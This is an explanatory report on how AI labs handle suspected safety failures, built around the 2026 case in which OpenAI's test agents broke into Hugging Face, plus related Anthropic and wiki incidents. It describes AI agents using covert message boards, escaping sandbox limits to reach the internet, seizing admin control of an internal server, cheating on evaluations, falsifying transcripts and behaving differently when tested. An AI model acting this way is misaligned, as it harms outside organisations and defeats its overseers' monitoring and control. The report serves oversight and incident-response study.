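# Incident response at AI labs: judging a suspected safety failure and dividing staff between the investigation and other safety work

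## What a safety incident at an AI lab is, and why staffing it is a choice

Incident response is the coordinated work of containing a harmful event, limiting the damage and getting back to normal. Hospitals, airlines and software companies all do it. Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do it for a newer kind of event, in which a model takes a dangerous action nobody asked for. In the best documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. When a lab sees signs of such an event, it has to decide, often within hours, how many of its safety specialists to take off their other work.

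### Labs, runs and teams

The state law *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both initial and later rounds of training. Examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which a lab builds a model. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) using a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either process is called a training run. Many of the tasks now require the model to act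 as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through many steps without supervision. A model can therefore act on real computers well before anyone decides whether to release it.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Labs usually run them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. When OpenAI tests hacking ability, it switches off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out the most the model could do. This makes sense as measurement, but it means the lab runs the model at its least restrained. Internal deployment is the lab's own use of a model, for instance to write code. Outsiders see little of it, and some of the models involved never go on sale.

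Labs divide safety work differently. Alignment researchers study why models pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and train them not to. Evaluation staff build and run the tests. Other safety staff build safeguards around a model, such as filters that block harmful requests and monitors that scan its written reasoning for signs of trouble. Security engineers protect weights, networks and passwords, traditionally against human intruders.

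These boundaries can change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). It said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Whichever description is fairer, the expertise needed to test a suspect model is spread across several leaders, and someone has to bring it together.

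### What counts as a suspected safety failure

A suspected safety failure is an unconfirmed sign that a model has acted dangerously or that a safeguard has failed. For example, Anthropic found evidence in the summer of 2026 that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A warning is any report or alert of a suspected safety failure, whether it comes from a monitor, an employee or an outsider. It is a false alarm if there was no real failure.

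A safety failure differs from a lab's more ordinary problems because the dangerous step originates in the model's own behaviour or in a safeguard that should have stopped it. In a security breach, someone gains access to information or systems without authorization. For example, a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password and copies files. In a software outage, a service stops working, perhaps because a disk has filled up. In customer misuse, the model does what the customer asks, but the request is harmful, as when a fraudster has it write a thousand phishing emails.

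Nobody knows an incident's origin on the first day. When an internal service at OpenAI went down in early July 2026, it looked like an outage, but responders then found that the company's own agents had compromised it. An agent that enters another company's servers has also committed a security breach by any normal definition. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional safety or security categories, and that recognising it can take a combination of specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (everything done to a model after pre-training). A wrong label does practical harm because an engineer who receives an outage ticket will try to restore the service and may have no reason to ask what the model was trying to do.

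The legal category is much narrower. California's "critical safety incident" covers death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Most warnings will fall far short of that threshold, but they can still matter. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest labs, treats near-misses and even false positives as potentially relevant to safety.

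### The stages of a response

A full response runs through seven stages. Each one produces something that the next stage needs.

| Stage | What staff do | What they hand on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Notice a sign that something is wrong | A warning, with the logs behind it |
| Triage | Sort the warning by credibility (the probability that it is true) and possible severity | A level of urgency and a list of people who must respond |
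| Containment | Limit possible harm before the cause is known: pause a run, cut network access, lock the weights | A stable situation with the evidence intact |
| Investigation | Find out what happened and why | A probable cause and a list of affected systems and models |
| Model check | Test whether the model and its relatives are safe to run | A result for each model, with any conditions on its use |
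| Restart | Approve or refuse a return to normal running | Resumed work, usually under closer watch |
| Review | Examine how the response itself went | Changes to monitors, rules and staffing |

An investigation uses logs, transcripts and people's recollections of particular days to establish what happened. A model check uses new experiments to find out what the model would do if someone ran it again. The two are easy to confuse because both examine the same model, but a lab can finish one and fail at the other. For example, investigators might trace an escape to a software flaw and fix that flaw, while the model keeps its tendency to look for another. Continuing safety work is the monitoring, evaluations, safeguards and alignment research that were under way before the warning, much of it on models that have nothing to do with the incident.

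Labs borrowed most of this sequence from cybersecurity. The standard American guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were then fairly rare and usually over in a day or two, so a separate team could handle them. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and many departments take part, so the 2025 edition organises the work around detecting, responding and recovering, with lessons fed back as they arise. This matters for staffing because a lab can lend six people to an incident for two days with little disruption, but if it lends them for two months, some other project does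 not get done.

Incident response also borrows from software operations, the work of keeping online services running. One borrowed practice is the on-call responder, a staff member on a rota who must answer alerts at any hour. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry adaptation of the cybersecurity cycle to AI, includes two more: an incident commander, who is accountable for the response, and a "blameless post-mortem", a review that looks for faults in the system rather than for someone to punish. The framework has no separate stage for checking the model; the nearest step is an instruction, at the end of recovery, to validate performance, safety and compliance before redeploying it.

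### When the suspected cause is a model

That one instruction can require a lot of work. After an ordinary break-in, engineers can often wipe a server and restore it from a clean backup. A model may not have one, because if a bad tendency arose during training, an earlier snapshot of the weights may carry it too. Nobody can find the tendency by reading the weights the way they would read a program. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, describes firewalls and malware detection as essential for such incidents but possibly insufficient.

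Testers may also struggle to reproduce the behaviour. Models can give different outputs to identical inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and small changes in the surrounding software can greatly change their behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during a hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs in the original setup, two hundred test runs would show about ten cases. If testers use a setup that cuts the rate a hundredfold, then about nine times in ten the same number of runs will show no cases and the model will look safe.

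Records of the original event help if staff can read and trust them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the Hugging Face incident, involved more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts.

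The model may also behave well because it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the international report, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Running more tests doesn't solve this, because a thousand good results from a model that recognises the test may be little more informative than ten. Testers therefore have to spend time making the test resemble the situation in which the trouble occurred.

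The lab must also decide which models to test. Every copy of a set of weights has the same tendencies, so a fault seen in one session is potentially present in every other session of that model. Related models may share the fault too, because labs train models in similar environments and use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations even on teacher models that customers never use. One alarming transcript can therefore give a lab reason to suspect a whole family of models, and larger families require more testing.

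### Twenty people, one report

Suppose a lab has twenty safety staff, spread over alignment, evaluation and safeguards, and all of them are busy. A monitor flags that an agent in a training run has found a password and may have used it on another company's server. The lab pauses the run. Managers estimate that a proper investigation needs seven people and that checking the model and two closely related models needs another six, which would leave seven for everything else.

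Each existing task has a minimum cover, the smallest staff it needs to continue during an incident. If monitoring needs five people to fill its shifts, evaluations of a model due for release need three, safeguards need two and alignment research needs one, the minimum cover is eleven people. The lab needs twenty-four people in total and has twenty.

Safety depends on the investigation, the model check and continuing safety work, all of which need these people. A thin investigation may miss part of the damage. Nelson and colleagues warn that after a superficial search for other targets, an incident can continue on those targets unnoticed. If the lab skimps on the model check, it may restart a dangerous model on weak evidence, or keep a harmless one out of use while pressure to release it builds. If it takes people off continuing safety work, alerts about other models go unread and the coming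 release gets a hurried evaluation. Alignment research can probably pause for a week without much harm, so it is the easiest place to find people and the work most likely to suffer if incidents become frequent.

The cybersecurity guide recommends prioritizing incidents by scope, likely impact, urgency and available resources rather than handling them first come, first served. This mainly helps rank incidents against each other, but a lab must also weigh a suspected incident, which may be a false alarm, against the safety work that investigating it would interrupt. California requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not specify how many people they must assign.

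The four missing people can come from outside the safety teams. Security engineers can trace logins and network traffic, infrastructure engineers can rebuild the setup in which the model misbehaved, and the researchers who trained the model know its data and settings best. Some of those researchers will be free if containment has paused their run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends drawing on people and procedures from incident response outside AI, and OpenAI moved staff onto security, safety and alignment work after the Hugging Face incident. Staffing the investigation this way takes time mostly from work on products and new capabilities. It still takes some from safety work, because the newcomers need briefing and the twenty people best able to brief them are already short of time. The researchers who built the model also have an interest in seeing it run again, which is a reason to let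 them supply facts for the model check but leave the verdict to someone else.

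## The 2026 incidents: which warnings came and what was decided

A lab can divide its staff between an investigation and other safety work only after deciding there is something to investigate. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to decide this. In late May 2026, on 27 June and on 5 July, people at the company saw signs of what its agents were doing. Testing stopped for a few days at most, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

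Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from a technical report and a blog post that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, the research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They studied the agents' actions, and only incidentally the staff's. Their work therefore can't confirm or correct OpenAI's account of who told whom in May and June.

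### Late May: a team sees agents on the internet

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents practised on separate tasks, and for many of those tasks OpenAI did not intend them to contact each other or go online. But they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package manager (a service that stores and delivers software components) that was connected to the internet. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

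Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has published very little about this. It doesn't name the team or anyone the team told, and it mentions no discussion of pausing the training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the team understood how the agents got online, and one team's observations don't show that the company as a whole knew.

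Training continued, which probably reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. It found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became more common as the run progressed.

A September statement from OpenAI, reprinted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, suggests a possible reason why the May sighting did not become an incident. The company wrote that it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) largely as a research question and communicated such findings in research publications such as system cards, the documents labs publish about a model's abilities and risks. It had already reported some early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways like this. A team used to this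 approach would have had a place to record what it saw and no obvious reason to alert the security staff. This is a guess about the May team, but it is consistent with what happened over the next two months.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation run

ExploitGym is a hacking evaluation whose 898 tasks test whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. On 26 June, agents working on these tasks gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a scan for ways to connect to other machines) in its research environment. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation run did not have to stop.

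The responders found the source and described the behaviour correctly, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. OpenAI has not published their reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so a port sweep during the test can look like the assigned task carried out slightly outside the intended targets. But OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for this test and was relying on the sandbox to contain the agents. Agents that could move through the network using a shared service had already weakened that containment. Tracing the alert to a hacking test should therefore have made the responders more worried, even though it made the behaviour less surprising.

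OpenAI dates the discovery of an unauthorised Artifactory account to 5 July, which suggests that on 27 June staff knew that agents were misusing the service but not that agents controlled it. The agents had created two accounts with administrator powers on 26 June, and a check of the user list would probably have revealed them.

It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI says on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they determined this. If they advised, somebody else received the advice and may have heard about the message board that day, but if they decided alone, the warning may not have reached anyone beyond the people on shift.

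The run continued. On 29 June agents began executing their own commands inside Artifactory, and they kept this access until the service broke down under their traffic late on 4 July.

### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert about the outage until the next day, 5 July, and WIRED pointed out that the company has not explained the delay. During the recovery, responders found the unauthorised account, unapproved file stores and new code that could run commands. These showed that someone or something had taken over Artifactory at administrator level, so the staff opened a security incident.

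They then took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the password that many research jobs had been sharing and blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator powers. According to OpenAI's event table, a rebuilt Artifactory was online about five and a half hours after the incident was opened. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

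This was a good repair of a damaged service. But OpenAI describes no check of the model before the restart, so it seems nobody tested whether the agents would look for another way out. As a side effect, the rebuild also wiped the message board, including the agents' notes, which may have made the problem look solved. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which would have reassured anyone watching.

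The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart. That afternoon they set up a second message board, this time using folder names as messages. These agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet access were available, and replacing the server had not changed the model.

The restart probably affected Hugging Face more than the decision of 27 June, although critics have paid more attention to the June decision. The break-in happened during evaluations that ran after 7 July. If the on-call staff had stopped the run in June, they would probably have prevented the outage and might have prompted a closer look. But if OpenAI had later restarted the same evaluation, with the same model and the same safeguards missing, the break-in could easily still have happened.

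### 8 to 21 July: Hugging Face raises the alarm first

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They believed that Hugging Face might hold material useful for ExploitGym. OpenAI's staff received no alert during the attack. The company already ran reasoning monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. A few agents recognised the attack as wrong and declined to take part. None of them told a human, according to a letter to OpenAI from Representative Casar (2026).

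OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now runs would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the comparison is generous, because OpenAI improved those monitors after the incident specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it. If monitors had covered ExploitGym in early July, they would not have had that advantage.

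Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but did not name the system's owner. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had cleaned up after a takeover of an internal service that the company's own hacking agents used. But many organisations run AI agents, and so do criminals, so the announcement did not point to OpenAI in particular. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there connected the two incidents on 17 July.

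The alert that finally led responders to act came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began to shut down the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the monitoring tool.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) inferred from OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference in August that OpenAI learned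 it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

In that first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but connecting the alert with the break-in required information from Hugging Face. Accounts differ slightly on when the companies first spoke. OpenAI gives the date as 17 July, while The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, drawing on Reuters and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, puts it at around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had called in the FBI. Both could be right if the first message was a routine customer enquiry that never reached the people investigating the attack.

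OpenAI has since stressed that it went public the day after it understood what had happened. That was quick, but it was also eight days after the attack ended and about eight weeks after the team saw agents on the internet in May.

### Who knew about the message board?

OpenAI says that in early July the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". This is hard to reconcile with its account of June, because its own responders had identified the board on 27 June. Another team had seen an agent using it a month before that.

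Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already written in an August social media post, quoted by WIRED, that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the investigation's theory had been wildly different from what the company knows now. WIRED could not establish why the employees who knew of the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives. Asked about this, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

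The two statements are compatible if the people who knew did not pass the information on. On-call staff might have closed the June alert with a note that nobody reopened in July, and the May team might have filed its observation as research. The failure would then be one of escalation, because the people deciding on the restart lacked information that others at the company had. Alternatively, somebody may have mentioned the board to the leaders, who thought little of it. OpenAI's sentence does not distinguish between these explanations, since it covers both the board's existence and its significance. Stuckey's post points to the first. OpenAI has not published the messages or tickets that would show which explanation is correct.

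The July responders' beliefs about the agents matter just as much. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage prompted an internal investigation, which showed that agents had compromised Artifactory. The responders also cancelled the agents' credentials, so they evidently saw the agents' access as part of the problem. If they had concluded by 7 July that models under test had taken over an internal service, they were dealing with a suspected safety failure, whether or not they had heard of a message board. OpenAI does not make clear whether they reached that conclusion before or after the restart.

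The habit of treating such events as security problems may explain much of this. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page it has updated since the summer, that it at first understood even the Hugging Face attack primarily as a security issue. On 5 and 6 July, the responders had likewise looked for the vulnerability, closed it and restored the service.

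#### What staff could have known at the time

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, so it helps to separate what people inside OpenAI had seen by 7 July from what came out later. By then, one team had seen agents online when they should not have been. Another group had seen agents use a shared service to move through the network, and a third had found that service under unauthorised control. Anyone who put these together could reasonably have asked whether the agents would get out again, even without knowing anything about Hugging Face. A model check could have partly answered that question.

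Nobody could have predicted which company the agents would attack, or that they would discover several previously unknown software flaws to do it. OpenAI did not find that cheating had increased during training until a review after the incident. Agents had also used exposed passwords to create a repository on Hugging Face as early as 26 May, which looks like a warning in hindsight. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and nothing it has published suggests that staff noticed at the time.

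The individuals involved can fairly be defended. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised offensive operation. An engineer who finds a package server overloaded on a holiday weekend has little reason to suspect something with no known precedent.

The defence works less well for the company, because some of its employees had complained about the gap that let the attack go unnoticed. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of a New York Times story of 29 September about the complaints. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper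 saw the emails, so the story is stronger than most anonymous accounts, but its claim that no extra security measures followed rests on what the employees told it. The emails concerned monitoring in general and did not predict an attack, but test monitoring was missing in July.

Another anonymous remark suggests that staff had grown used to such incidents. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited an employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, the on-call staff in June may have compared the message board with earlier oddities that had proved harmless, and expected it to be harmless too.

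#### What OpenAI concedes and what critics add

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post of the same day, it wrote that they "should have", an admission of fault that the report does not quite make. The blog post is franker in general. It lists weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident, with the May sighting as its example.

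Outside critics mostly accept OpenAI's dates and object to its decisions. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked WIRED why, if OpenAI had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory, it was not monitoring the tests long before the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an investigation, called it reckless to keep testing after staff detected problem behaviour, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

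Casar similarly complained that OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that evaluations continued each time. That is accurate for June. In July, evaluations were interrupted for about two days, and the better criticism is that OpenAI used the time to repair the server and not to examine the models. Casar's letter also lists questions that OpenAI had left unanswered. One is how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or evaluation. Another concerns reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. The answers would help to show whether the on-call staff in June were dealing with something new or routine.

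### How other incidents came to light

OpenAI's incident was the most serious of its kind that a lab made public in the summer of 2026. Several others followed within weeks, and they came to light in different ways.

| Incident | Who found it, and how | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to an alert of its own | From Hugging Face, 3 days after the attack ended; from OpenAI, after 8 days |
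| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Two outside researchers, searching for signs of stray agents | From Reuters, about 16 weeks after the activity began |
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, rereading its evaluation records | From Anthropic, 9 days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online | The UK AI Security Institute, in its own testing | From the institute, on 4 August |

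The wiki case is the most damaging to OpenAI's account of itself. From mid-May, its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. Counts of their activity range from more than 15,000 edits to nearly 20,000 posts. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup pages and continued. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd came across the activity in late August. About half the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI.

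Reuters published the story on 4 September and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Company officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI denies that its lawyers put pressure on anyone, but this denial is narrower than the employees' claim, which was about executives.

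Nolan also reports that Representative Pat Ryan and Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that the company refused to answer. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report about the wiki, but has not confirmed when.

When OpenAI found out about the wiki matters for judging its decisions in June and July. According to Blumenthal's letter, the researchers believe the company knew by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. If they are right, people at OpenAI knew of the wiki, a second unauthorised message board, at about the time the on-call staff were looking at the first. It would then be much harder to argue that the missed signals are clear only in hindsight. If OpenAI learned of the wiki only in August, the case is evidence about its openness but not about its earlier decisions. The company's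 September statement gives no date.

OpenAI said it stayed silent because the wiki resembled cases of misalignment it had already described in research publications. It followed the usual procedure for security incidents with Hugging Face because that attack had breached another company's security. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats this as a real distinction, since spam on a dormant wiki does little measurable harm. But a lab trying to learn what its models will do has as much reason to care about the wiki as about Hugging Face. In both cases, agents working on separate tasks found a place to meet, helped each other cheat and took steps to avoid being caught.

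After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It announced this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an evaluation environment that another company ran.

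The review found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have got online, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about one run in 23,500, so a check of 1,000 random runs would have had roughly a 96% chance of finding nothing. Only a search of nearly all the runs was likely to find them. Anthropic began that search because a competitor had been caught out, and it encouraged other labs to do the same.

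The Mythos 5 case differs in that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. The model misused that access, and the testers themselves reported it.

There is much less information about Meta. WIRED lists it and the Chinese startup Moonshot among the companies whose models were involved in similar episodes, but gives no details of what the models did, who noticed or how long the companies took to disclose them.

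## Who receives a warning, who decides, and what must be reported

Escalation means passing a warning to people with more authority or other expertise. Decision rights are the rules on who may stop a run, restrict a model or approve a restart. OpenAI had trouble with both in the summer of 2026. What staff had seen in May and June apparently never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. The company has since changed its procedures, and some of the changes would probably have helped.

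### From a warning to someone who can act

A warning takes the shortest route when it comes from an automated monitor. OpenAI has connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning to a system that notifies security and research staff, ideally within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. The staff who respond can end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. But a monitor helps only with runs it is connected to and behaviour it can recognise.

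An employee's warning usually takes longer, because the employee has to persuade somebody. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to raise worries about AI safety in ordinary research and product discussions. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance department or use a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance consults subject experts and may then take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (safety leaders from across the company who assess whether safeguards are adequate) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

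For reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the same policy promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed these new timelines and the separate category for AI safety concerns, but the policy sets no time limits for those concerns. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to give staff who manage the risk of critical incidents an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, with monthly updates. This is useful in a dispute about policy, but monthly updates are too slow when a training run is the danger, because it can do a lot of damage in that time.

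Compliance also answers a narrower question than the employee may have asked, because it checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Suppose an engineer reports that agents in a training run are leaving each other notes, and the manager responsible has already looked at the notes and chosen to continue. Compliance could reasonably close the case without anyone testing the agents. OpenAI designed the process this way because safety concerns need a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. This is fair, since compliance officers are poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it makes the policy better suited to a disagreement about a product launch than to an emergency.

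Warnings that reach top executives can also go unheeded. The two employees who complained about test monitoring went straight to top executives, who put the release schedule first. The New York Times story *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) revealed their emails. Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If this is right, the priorities of the executives who received the warning were a bigger problem for the employees than the route it took.

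Outsiders have the hardest time reporting a suspected failure, because they may not know whose model they are looking at and can't page anyone. Independent security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. These were ordinary security flaws, but a company that finds a stray agent on its servers may have to use the same contact address. A lab therefore needs someone who reads outside reports and can check them against what its models were doing at the time.

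### What the labs have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU code of practice, outlines two internal plans. The AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers many kinds of safety incident. The Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan covers security breaches, some of which the company may also have to report.

Under the safety plan, OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff decide whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then contain it if necessary and establish its root cause, scope and impact. After the investigation, the company makes longer-term fixes and holds a retrospective "if needed". Meanwhile, it works out whether it has to report the incident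 to anyone.

This is a sensible sequence, but the published outline sets no deadlines for the internal steps and doesn't name the response teams or identify who can stop a run. A responder would need these details in an emergency. The framework's risk assessments apply mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The incident plan is broader and could have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack, but staff treated the July outage as a security incident.

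Other labs have published less about incidents than about dangerous capabilities. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has corporate bodies review and approve a response plan when a model's test results reach an alert threshold. It gives as examples the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These councils can weigh a release carefully, but the framework doesn't explain who acts before they can meet.

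The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to an incident plan. It puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the policy, and staff can report breaches to that officer anonymously. The company also promised procedures and practice exercises for emergencies. Its examples were pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They did not include a model breaking into other organisations during a test, as Claude models later did.

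xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 lists steps the company may take if it learns of an imminent and seriously harmful event. It may contact the police, cut off user accounts or temporarily shut a system down. The wording leaves all of this to the company's discretion. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 would stop development of a model that posed a critical risk and restrict access to a small group of experts, and a leadership team decides whether a model can be released. Neither document sets out how an engineer's warning at night would reach someone with the authority to stop a run.

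Labs revise these documents often, and a lab with no public plan may still have a private one. Keeping some details private is reasonable, because a list of containment steps could help an intruder, and possibly a model. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents read the public paper and code for the evaluation they were taking and used them to plan. But if a lab publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has a good plan or none. A lab could publish its roles and time limits without revealing its technical defences.

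### When nobody clearly owns the problem

In July, OpenAI's responders repaired a server, while the company still treated misalignment largely as a matter for researchers. Under this division, both teams can meet their own standards and still leave the model running if security engineers assume that researchers are studying the agent's behaviour and researchers assume that security has contained it.

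In August, OpenAI announced a four-part escalation protocol for misaligned behaviour, which it is adding to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

Severity triggers will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The behaviour the internal team saw in late May would have matched the first two. The triggers are probably the most useful of the four changes, because someone who notices something odd will no longer have to understand it before reporting it. But the examples closely follow the last incident, so the next one may match them less well.

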